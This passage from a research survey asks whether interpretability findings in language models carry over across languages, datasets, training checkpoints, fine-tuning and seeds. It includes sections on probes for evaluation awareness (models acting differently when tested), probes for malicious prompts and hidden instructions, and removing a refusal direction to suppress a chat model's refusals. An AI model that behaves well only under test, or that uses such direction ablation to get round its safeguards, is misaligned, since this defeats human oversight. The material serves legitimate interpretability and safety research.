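Within one multilingual model, a researcher can often patch directly, without the learned map. For example, Ferrando and Costa-jussà's English number direction changed Spanish verbs without any adjustment. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) patches activations between word-translation prompts, such as one asking for the French word for "mill", to study whether concepts are shared.

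Direct patches also need a control, because they may transfer the language along with the content. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) patches in the activation from the same prompt in another language, then repeats the experiment with an activation from an unrelated prompt in that language. If both patches have the same effect, they are probably transferring the language and not the content.

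### Shared heads for shared tasks

*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared English and Chinese IOI in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. ChatGPT translated the prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. The model ranked the correct name above the wrong one on 100% of the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones.

One study of indirect object identification (IOI) in English and Chinese counted how often each attention head made a large contribution, using 50 prompts per language. The counts had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages and 0.48 between English IOI and an unrelated English task, so a correlation about two-thirds as high could appear without a shared task. Patching gave more specific evidence by showing that mostly the same heads did the same jobs in both languages, such as detecting the repeated name or copying the other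 one.

Zhang and colleagues also found similar circuits in GPT-2 small and in a Chinese-only model with the same architecture. Head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, so the similarity is in the roles that heads play. The circuits still differ in how they suppress names. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the scores of names they attend to, while the Chinese model has a head that suppresses the repeated name through a different mechanism.

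Subject-verb agreement shows in more detail when languages share heads. Gidi and colleagues studied 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, four whose verbs don't in the cases tested, and English, which adds an "s" only in the third person singular. The important heads were much more similar between two languages with changing verbs than between a language with changing verbs and one without. Similarity was highest when they measured how far patching restored the preference for the right verb form over the wrong one, rather than how much it raised the right form's score alone.

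English provides the best test because the language stays the same while the grammar changes. Changing the subject from "I" to "you" leaves the verb unchanged, but changing it to "he" turns "sing" into "sings". The heads used for English were more similar to those used for the 24 languages when the verb had to change. This suggests that the grammatical operation matters more than the language. However, every prompt was an explicit request for a conjugation, as in "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense", so the same heads might not handle agreement in ordinary sentences.

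Gidi and colleagues also report that heads shared by two languages divide their attention in similar ways, with an average similarity of 0.93. They recorded only how much attention goes to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and the last category gets most of it in every group. Even the average profiles for languages with and without changing verbs have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, so 0.93 is hard to interpret without a baseline.

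Forming the past tense is an operation that English verbs need and Chinese verbs do not. In Qwen2-0.5B, Zhang and colleagues found attention heads that, in both languages, promote the verb to be repeated, and others that favour past tense forms and are frequently active only in English. Switching off the last few feed-forward blocks reduced the model's accuracy at choosing past over present forms in English from 97% to 47%, which is about chance. In Chinese, the model's top prediction was the right verb on 25% of prompts before the change and 24% after. The contrast supports an English-specific step, although the Chinese score started too low to show much damage.

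### Shared heads can carry different signals

Franco and colleagues looked at both which heads take part and what signals they receive. Their 800 prompts cover every combination of four languages, four sentence frames and two name orders. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits used mostly the same heads and feed-forward blocks in every language. But when they compared the signals passing between components, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Name order therefore affects mGPT's circuit more than language does, much as it mattered more than the sentence frame in GPT-2 small. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language but not by name order.

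The circuits also differed more between less closely related languages. In mGPT, the distance between circuits correlated with differences in syntax (0.83) and with distance in the language family tree (0.88). Gemma showed the same pattern. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive. The four languages give only six pairs, which aren't independent because each language appears in three of them.

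Different signals don't necessarily mean a different computation. The comparison treats each direction as either the same or different, so two nearly parallel directions count as a complete mismatch. Franco and colleagues also didn't test whether a signal from one language would work in another.

### Features that are active in several languages

Another approach breaks activations into features, which are directions that each respond to a limited range of inputs. Harrasse and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, which imitate a model's feed-forward blocks with a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. Each feature can write to all later layers. They scored how evenly a feature's activity is spread over the five languages:

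H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ / log 5

Here pₗ is language l's share of the text sequences in which the feature is active. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one split evenly between French and German scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five languages scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The pattern appeared whether English made up 90%, 20% or none of the training data. This supports the idea of a common format in the middle layers and shows that the format needn't be English. The pattern didn't appear in four-layer models.

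The late layers contain features that determine the output language. When Harrasse and colleagues switched off the features for one language and added those for another, the right word in the new language moved up the model's ranking, although getting it to the top usually took further changes. This shows that the model can keep much of the content while changing the language.

A feature that is active in two languages may still have different effects in them. Bogdanov and Huang tested this in five models, using maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They extracted features with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a small number of features, here 128. For each problem, they took the features active in two languages, replaced their values in one language with those from the other, and measured how much the next-token prediction changed.

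They then trained a second set of autoencoders to produce similar features for the same problem in every language. This made the languages look more alike at nearly every layer, but made swaps less disruptive at only 39 of the 78 layers tested.

| Model | Features active in both languages, before alignment training | Layers where alignment training made swaps less disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 11 of 11 |
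| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

Even the successes are not clear-cut, because the measure is disruption per shared feature, which can fall just because more features are shared. At layer 17 of Qwen3-1.7B, alignment training counts as an improvement by this measure, but swaps changed the model's top prediction 30% of the time after training, up from 26% before.

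The Gemma results show most clearly why shared features aren't enough. Before alignment training, about 90% of the model's active features were the same in any two languages, yet swapping their values between languages changed the top prediction between 18% and 63% of the time, depending on the layer. In a control at one layer, values from a different maths problem were about as disruptive as values from the same problem in another language, so much of the sharing may have little to do with the particular problem. Across all the models, the most consistently shared features marked things like the end of a sentence or that the final answer was near.

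### Which claims can languages support?

Languages work well as environments for testing whether a model uses the same components across them. Multilingual models mostly do for IOI and agreement, as long as the languages require the same operation. A claim that components are shared needs a baseline from an unrelated task, and it makes sense only within one model.

The evidence for identical signals is weaker. Some directions transfer without conversion, but the IOI circuits contain many language-specific signals, and features active in two languages often can't be exchanged without changing the prediction. Anyone who plans to use a direction found in English to control a model's behaviour in Portuguese should test it in Portuguese first.

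A model can perform the same abstract computation in different languages using different components and signals, which is why triangulation allows a different circuit in each language. To support the claim that the computation is the same, a researcher has to show that changing an intermediate value, such as the subject's number, has the predicted effect in every language, and that any learned map fails on placebo circuits. The transfers of grammatical number and of capital cities each meet part of this standard for a single step. No one has yet met it for a whole circuit such as IOI.

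## What goes wrong when datasets or domains serve as environments?

Datasets are the easiest environments to obtain because other people have already collected and labelled them. But their makers rarely designed them to differ from one another in a single known way. The datasets may share a surface cue, so that an explanation based on that cue passes the invariance test in all of them. Or they may differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference caused a failure.

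### Different names, same cue

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) looked for surface cues in 14 benchmarks, most of them tests of truthfulness, inference or common sense. They gave a simple classifier only six features of each answer, including its length and its numbers of negations and hedges, and not the question. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

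On HaluEval QA, the classifier separated hallucinated answers from accurate ones with an AUC of 0.973. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples word for word from HaluEval QA, and on those examples the AUC was 0.971. A researcher who found a "hallucination direction" in one benchmark and confirmed it on the other might have found a direction for answer length both times.

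Datasets with separate origins can still share a cue. MedHallu pairs conclusions from medical papers with false ones written by a language model, and word count alone separates the two with an AUC of 0.710. In TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the most useful feature was the number of negations. Namjoo and colleagues note that this cue is partly legitimate, because the right response to a misconception is often a denial. It would still mislead anyone looking for a direction that represents truth in general.

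### Too many differences at once

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous information and hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. The prompts came from 18 datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets and holds out a random fifth of the prompts at a time. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time.

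Many of these datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. A second classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the model's internal features 96.6% of the time. The gap between the two kinds of test was still 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that mix the two classes, so single-class datasets don't explain the whole problem.

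To find the features responsible, Fomin compared each feature's weight w in the full classifier with its weight w₋ᵢ when dataset i is left out:

retention = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i

If a feature's weight is 2.0 in the full classifier but 0.2 without one set of emails, its retention is 0.1. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the top features, depending on the model, owed their weight to particular datasets.

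Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a surface cue. If only one dataset contained instructions hidden in emails, a feature that detects such attacks would also lose its weight when that dataset was left out. A poor score on a held-out dataset is also ambiguous. Emails with hidden instructions differ from blunt harmful requests in length, layout, vocabulary, topic and type of attack, and any of these differences could explain the score.

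The result also depends heavily on which dataset the researcher holds out. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 29 datasets, in which accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with about 0.01 across random folds. The choice of dataset affected accuracy more than the type of probe did.

### Probes for whether a prompt is a test

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, has had both faults. Safety evaluations would be misleading if a model behaved well only when tested, so researchers look for signs of this ability in activations. A common method is to train a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions also differ in format, with fixed layouts and lettered options, and the probe could be detecting the format instead.

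Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two explanations with a crossed design that varied context (whether a prompt comes from a test or from a user) and format (whether it is structured like a benchmark or casual). Three of the four combinations came from existing datasets. For the fourth, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote real user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

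Devbunova trained a standard probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual user requests, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activation at the last token, and trained a second probe on all four groups. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation at layer 24.

| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
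| Test, benchmark | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (exam, science and maths questions) | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of dialogue understanding | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User, casual | ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User, benchmark | ShareGPT requests, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With only the first and third rows, the standard probe looks almost perfect. All four rows together show the effect of each factor. Averaged over the two contexts, changing the format from casual to benchmark raises the standard probe's rate from 0% to about 97%. Averaged over the two formats, changing the context from user to test raises it only from 47% to 49%. For the second probe, changing the format changes the rate by 3 percentage points, and changing the context changes it by 96.

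Devbunova also had the casual user requests rewritten in a formal, academic tone, without changing their structure. The standard probe still classified almost none of them as evaluations. Conversational and academic prompts would therefore have been useless environments for testing this probe, because changing the tone doesn't change the cue it relies on.

The evidence against the standard probe is strong, at least for this model, but the evidence that the second probe detects context is much weaker. Devbunova tested the second probe on a held-out fifth of the same four groups, and each group has its own sources. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise MuTual's dialogues and DeepSeek's style of rewriting without representing evaluation. Devbunova describes the casual test group as a proxy, and an opening line of dialogue is a poor example of a casual test because it may contain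 nothing to answer.

The deployment label is also debatable for a user's request in multiple-choice form. The label reflects where the request came from, but the model receives only the text and might reasonably take it for a test. The experiment shows that the probe follows format, but not whether format is a misleading cue or part of evaluation awareness.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same crossed prompts to study the judgements of 32 models, not their activations. The best model had an AUC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts and 0.491, about chance, on the crossed prompts.

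On 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a probe from Nayan and colleagues kept an AUC of at least 0.98 after rewrites that cut one Gemma model's own accuracy from 58% to 34%. They conclude that the activations contain a signal that doesn't depend on format. However, in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) recovered the labels of the same 400 prompts from word counts alone, with an AUC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" pointed to one class and words such as "write" to the other. The probe could have kept using these cues if the rewrites left enough of them in place.

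### When each label has its own dataset

When each class comes from its own dataset, class and dataset are completely confounded. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined probes for types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 problems each from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation of some observations). At layer 32 of 40, a probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

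As a control, they trained a probe to predict the source dataset, and it also scored 100%. This was inevitable because each type of reasoning came from exactly one dataset, so the two probes had the same labels. Another possible cue was the number of options, which is two in αNLI and four in the other benchmarks. When they removed αNLI, a probe still separated the remaining two types almost perfectly, so the number of options can't be the only cue.

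Their main control was a residual analysis:

1. Fit a regression that predicts each activation from the problem's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response.
2. Subtract the prediction, leaving a residual.
3. Train a new probe on the residuals.

Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the entire separation, but the control can't show this. Suppose an activation averages 6 on deductive problems, 3 on inductive ones and 1 on abductive ones. The regression can predict these averages from the source alone, and subtracting them leaves an average of 0 for every type. A linear probe can then barely separate the types, whether the original difference came from format or reasoning.

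Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal. They leave to later work a milder version that subtracts only the effects of option count and response length. They also tried to steer the model from one type of reasoning to another and found no significant advantage over random directions (p = 0.286), but this test used at most 15 problems. The study does establish that perfect probe accuracy on these three benchmarks is not evidence of separate reasoning mechanisms. Source prediction and residual analysis would be more informative if each dataset contained all three types of reasoning.

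### Predicting behaviour on shifted inputs

Experiments with controlled changes give a more encouraging picture. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether a mechanism found on familiar prompts could predict when a model would answer unfamiliar ones correctly. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks:

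- IOI, with an explicit instruction to output the name that isn't repeated;
- PriceTag, which asks whether a price lies between two bounds;
- RAVEL, which asks for a city's country;
- MMLU, the multiple-choice exam questions;
- UnlearnHP, in which the model has to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

Each task had two shifted versions, which mostly changed one background condition without changing the rule for the right answer. For example, one version of the IOI task replaced American names with Chinese ones, which lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%.

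Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that earlier research proposed for the task. In IOI, a key variable is whether the right name comes first or second. The method has three steps:

1. On familiar prompts, find the part of the activations that carries this variable, by checking that swapping it between prompts changes the answer as the algorithm predicts.
2. Take that part from a new prompt and patch it into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
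3. Count how often the model then picks the name in the position that the patched value should indicate. A high share predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with two baselines. One was the model's confidence, based on the probabilities it gives to the words of its answer. The other was a probe for correctness at the last token of the prompt. Researchers often choose this token without evidence that the model uses the information there. The table shows AUCs for the best variant of each method on one shifted version of each task.

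| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| PriceTag, new currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| RAVEL, worked examples all from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, added option stating "The correct answer is A" | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten shifted settings and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller on familiar prompts, and in PriceTag the last-token probe did better on them, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.91. However, the probe's AUC fell to 0.63 when the currency sign changed. A good score in one environment was therefore a poor guide to which method would perform well in another.

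Part of the improvement comes from the method and part from the choice of location. Comparing the same kind of correctness probe at different locations can separate the two. On IOI with Chinese names, the probe's AUC was 0.81 at the causal variable's location and 0.61 at the last token. But on reworded IOI prompts, a probe on background features did better than the one on the causal variable, with an AUC of 0.75 compared to 0.67. Intervention evidence is a good reason to expect a feature to transfer, but it doesn't guarantee that every use of the feature will.

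The method also needs a reasonable account of how the model does the task. MMLU covers subjects from law to algebra, so Huang and colleagues could use only a general mechanism for choosing among options. On familiar MMLU questions, the model's confidence predicted its correctness slightly better than counterfactual simulation did.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that a feature can also predict behaviour without causing it. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules classified every training string correctly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. The string "())(" satisfies only the counting rule, so testing a model on such strings shows which rule it learned.

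All the models did almost perfectly on familiar strings, but on new ones some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few single-layer models classified the new strings by their first symbol alone, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings.

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, distinguished positions where the closing parentheses outnumbered the opening ones. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The researchers then forced the heads to spread their attention evenly. This made models with one type of head less likely to follow the rule, as expected, but made models with another type more likely to follow it. The second type of head had therefore been working against the rule, even though its presence predicted that a model would follow it.

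The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6%, and its effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Someone who tested these heads only on familiar strings would have concluded that they hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues because the two teams predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict which of one model's answers are correct, so features that the model uses for the task have an obvious advantage. Li and colleagues predict which rule each of many models has learned, and any by-product of learning the rule can help with that.

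It is less clear how well either approach works on hard problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to predict from a model's internals whether it will still solve an olympiad problem after controlled changes, such as new numbers. In early trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time (chance is 50%).

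### Repairing a confounded set

A researcher can measure the problem before looking at any activations by training a classifier on surface features alone. If word counts or answer lengths recover the label in every dataset, a probe's success in every dataset is weak evidence. The classifier should cover several kinds of cue, because checking only one can miss most of the problem. On the prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, for example, length alone gave Noël an AUC of 0.595, so a check of length would have missed most of it.

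The most direct repair is to cross the surface factor with the concept, as Devbunova did. Some combinations won't exist in any dataset, so the researcher has to create them by rewriting the content of one group in the format of another. Not all content fits, so Devbunova first had a language model sort the user requests and rewrote only those that suited a benchmark format. For a fair comparison, the casual group should contain the same requests in their original form, since the requests that fit may differ in topic from the rest.

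Rewriting only one group of prompts can introduce a new cue. In Devbunova's design, any trace of DeepSeek's style marks a prompt as coming from a user. Having DeepSeek rewrite the benchmark questions too, with instructions to keep their format, would put that trace in both contexts.

Lengths need matching too. The median length was 248 characters for Devbunova's benchmark questions and 113 for the user requests. To match them, Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bins and drew the same number of user requests from each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each group. Devbunova matched only the two groups used to train the standard probe. The rewritten requests remained slightly longer and the MuTual lines shorter, so length could still have helped the second probe.

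The rewrites also need checking. Some of DeepSeek's multiple-choice questions came with answers already filled in. Before Devbunova removed these, the standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. Afterwards, it classified 94% to 95% that way. The leaked answers had made the prompts look less like tests and hidden part of the effect of format. A leak can therefore make a confounded probe look better than it is, as well as create a false signal.

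If rewriting items might change their meaning, a researcher can remove them instead. Namjoo and colleagues wrote a procedure that repeatedly deletes the pair of answers that most strengthens the surface cues, then restores any pairs that prove harmless. It cut TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 and lowered the AUC of their six features from 0.715 to 0.528. The procedure removes only cues that someone has listed, and deleting two-fifths of a benchmark may change which questions it covers.

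Some recent studies of evaluation awareness build controls into their data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derives its direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched in task, style and length, which differ only in whether the wording suggests a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) matches the length and format of positive and negative examples for some of its probes, and never splits the examples from one prompt between training and test data.

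Matched training data can't make up for confounded test data, however. The direction from the 16 pairs above is tested on separate datasets, a collection of real chats and three benchmarks. If it separates the chats from the benchmarks, format could still be the reason. The test set needs to cross context with format as the training set does, using sources the probe has never seen. For Devbunova's second probe, that could mean training without GSM8K, MuTual and ShareGPT, then testing on all four combinations of context and format built from those three.

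## Can training checkpoints and fine-tuning stages serve as environments?

Changing the template, language or dataset changes a model's input but not its weights. Between training checkpoints or fine-tuning stages, the weights change, though the prompts can stay the same. Further training can therefore alter the mechanism that an invariance test assumes is constant.

Suppose one attention head carries the subject's number to the verb early in training, and a different head does so at the end. An explanation that names the early head is correct for the early model but fails for the final one. This failure refutes only the claim that training preserved the head's role. If the explanation held at both stages, that would support the claim but do little to rule out surface cues, because the prompts contain the same cues at both stages.

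There are four main ways to divide cases by training, and each tests a different claim.

| Partition | What differs | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints (saved snapshots) of one training run | Amount of training | The explanation still holds as training continues |
| Base model and its fine-tuned version | Further training, for instance on chat data | Fine-tuning preserves the explanation |
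| Fine-tunes of one base model on different data | The data used after a common start | The explanation survives whatever the data |
| Retraining from another random seed | The random starting weights | This architecture and training data reliably produce the mechanism |

Testing a fine-tuned model adds little independent evidence beyond testing its base model. The fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and often stays close to them, so it inherits accidents of the original run, such as which of two redundant routes became stronger. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) checked some models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, where 1 means the same direction. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed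 too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

Models trained from different seeds don't inherit weights from one another, so agreement between them is better evidence of invariance than agreement between checkpoints or fine-tuning stages of one model. But an attention head's number in one model doesn't identify the corresponding head in another, so a researcher needs some other way to match them.

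### Checkpoints of one training run

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed four tasks, including IOI and subject-verb agreement, through 300 billion tokens of training in the Pythia models. Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, while the model continued to perform IOI.

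To test whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues identified the IOI circuit at the end of training and measured each of its steps at earlier checkpoints. For one step, they divided the effect of switching off the S-Inhibition heads' input to the Name Movers by the effect of switching off the input from all earlier heads. Once the circuit had formed, the scores for its steps stayed stable and were generally above 50%. The same kinds of head kept performing much of the task even as individual heads joined or left the circuit. These scores do not rule out other routes, and Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may show different trends.

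Later work on agreement found more internal change while behaviour stayed stable. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. The smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9% by step 2,000 of 143,000 and 91.7% at the end. The top three heads changed between those two points in all 11 models. In Pythia-1B, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried nearly all the number information early on, but by step 18,000 head 13.7 had become the most important.

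The neurons at the subject's position changed less. In the median Pythia-410M run, the neurons that mattered at every checkpoint after step 8,000 made up 85% of the smallest set found at any one of those checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, neurons gradually switched from sending their signal through head 15.7 to sending it through head 13.7. A researcher who compared heads would therefore report that the circuit had changed, even though comparing neurons would show that most of it had survived.

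Training can also change how much a circuit varies from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani tracked OLMo-2-1B, an open research model, over about 4 trillion training tokens. They measured what share of the top components for a prompt were also top components for at least 95% of the task's other prompts. This share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and then declined, reaching 7% for IOI in the last stage. By contrast, Gidi and colleagues found that agreement heads in a BLOOM model tended to become more similar across languages as training went on. An invariance result for templates or languages at one checkpoint may therefore not hold at another.

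### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found a circuit of 72 attention heads that Llama-7B uses to identify which object is in which box. They then ran the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. Two were fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data, one by updating all the weights and the other with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights.

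| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model's accuracy | Llama circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Chatbot conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (whole model) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored close to zero. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new circuit search on the arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one. Fine-tuning on different data had therefore kept the old heads and, in the arithmetic models, added others. However, the test kept every feed-forward block and the circuit's heads whole, so it provides little evidence about whether the connections between them had changed.

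Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, looked at connections, and chose mathematical tasks that the base models did badly. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA and extracted a circuit at each of several checkpoints, always keeping 5% of the connections. They defined the change rate as

change rate = average over successive checkpoints of (items added or removed) / (items in the initial circuit)

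During fine-tuning, the circuit's connections changed at two to three times the rate of its components. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires a circuit, whereas in earlier studies it mainly added components.

Part of this gap comes from how changes are counted. If a head has 20 selected connections and 19 of them change, the head still counts as unchanged. The change rate also isn't corrected for the differences that repeated extractions from a single checkpoint would produce, which can be large when a model has redundant routes. And because accuracy rose so much, the circuits before and after fine-tuning explain different behaviour. The early circuit reproduces the behaviour of a model that mostly gets the sums wrong, so one would expect a large change.

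The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the data. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI data and found that the existing mechanism grew stronger. Fine-tuning on corrupted data instead caused localised changes, and retraining on the original data reversed much of the damage.

### Do a base model's probes and directions still work in its chat version?

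Whether a direction transfers between training stages depends on the concept and on whether the researcher uses it to read or to steer. Du, Li and colleagues (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, 2025) took directions for truthfulness from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on the chat version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Used as probes, the base model's directions scored within 4 percentage points of the chat model's own directions on all six test sets. The base model's directions also steered the chat model's true-or-false answers about as well as its own did.

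Refusal gave the opposite result. Du and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, then removed it from the chat model's activations to suppress refusals or added it to cause them. The Tulu model in the table was fine-tuned separately from the same base model on different data.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
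|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Chat model itself | 1% | 100% |
| Tulu model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction hardly worked, but the Tulu model's worked fairly well, so two fine-tunes on different data had developed partly compatible directions. The training method also matters. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) fine-tuned the same base models with three training objectives and found that the refusal directions moved away from the base model's and from one another. One objective also required different training examples, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the objective.

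Tsatsos's results on detecting harmful prompts are more encouraging. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, using safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words (a safe example is "How can I kill a Python process?"). The probes were then applied unchanged to each model's chat version and to a distilled version, fine-tuned on text written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

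A probe can still work after rotation because its score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction. If rotation were the only problem and the two classes formed equal round clouds, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them after a rotation of θ, or 87% at 30°. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%.

A probe with a stable AUC can still fail in practice, because a filter needs a fixed threshold as well as a good ranking. On a second set of prompts, the base models' probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sound dangerous but are benign. With the same threshold, they flagged 38% to 68% of these requests in the distilled models.

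Surface cues also persist after fine-tuning. A classifier given only the text had an AUC of 0.640 on the second set, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the base models' probes. The weakest probe may transfer mostly because both models represent the same alarming words.

These findings are compatible with those on refusal, even though both studies included Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version. A probe only requires the two kinds of prompt to remain separated, while steering also requires later layers to respond to the direction by refusing. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests to begin with. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found a similar difference between probing and steering when they moved directions between models with a fitted linear map. Probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while steering kept less of its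 effect in 11 of 12 model pairs.

### Retraining from another seed

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 small architectures repeatedly, with 50 runs each for most of them and five for those the size of GPT-2 small. They matched heads by what they attend to:

1. Run two models on the same 100 prompts and record every head's attention pattern.
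2. Compare a head in one model with every head in the same layer of the other, using cosine similarity averaged over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest similarity.
4. Average this figure over all the other retrained models to get the head's stability.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average head stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Longer prompts lowered it further. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models more stable and barely affected performance. The residual stream, the running total of all components' outputs, was much more stable than the heads. Explanations in terms of directions in this stream may therefore carry over to a new seed better than lists of heads.

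The layer-by-layer figures need a baseline. If all eight heads in a layer attend to the same words, each will have a good match in another model, whatever its role. Bali and colleagues report that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while those in the middle are the most distinctive. Some of the dip in the middle may therefore arise because those heads are harder to match. Heads with similar attention patterns may also have different functions, because the patterns show which words a head attends to, but not what it copies from them.

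Some claims about seeds need no matching. Yao and colleagues found that, in every Pythia-410M run, a few late-layer heads carried the subject's grammatical number to the verb. They also found that agreement circuits generally needed fewer neurons as training progressed. In two runs the neuron count later rose again when the training loss spiked, so a checkpoint near a spike may represent its run poorly.

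A learned map between activation spaces can replace head-by-head matching, but it has the risks described for maps between languages. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that better alignment between two models does not mean that probes transfer better between them.

### Testing whether two models share an interpretation

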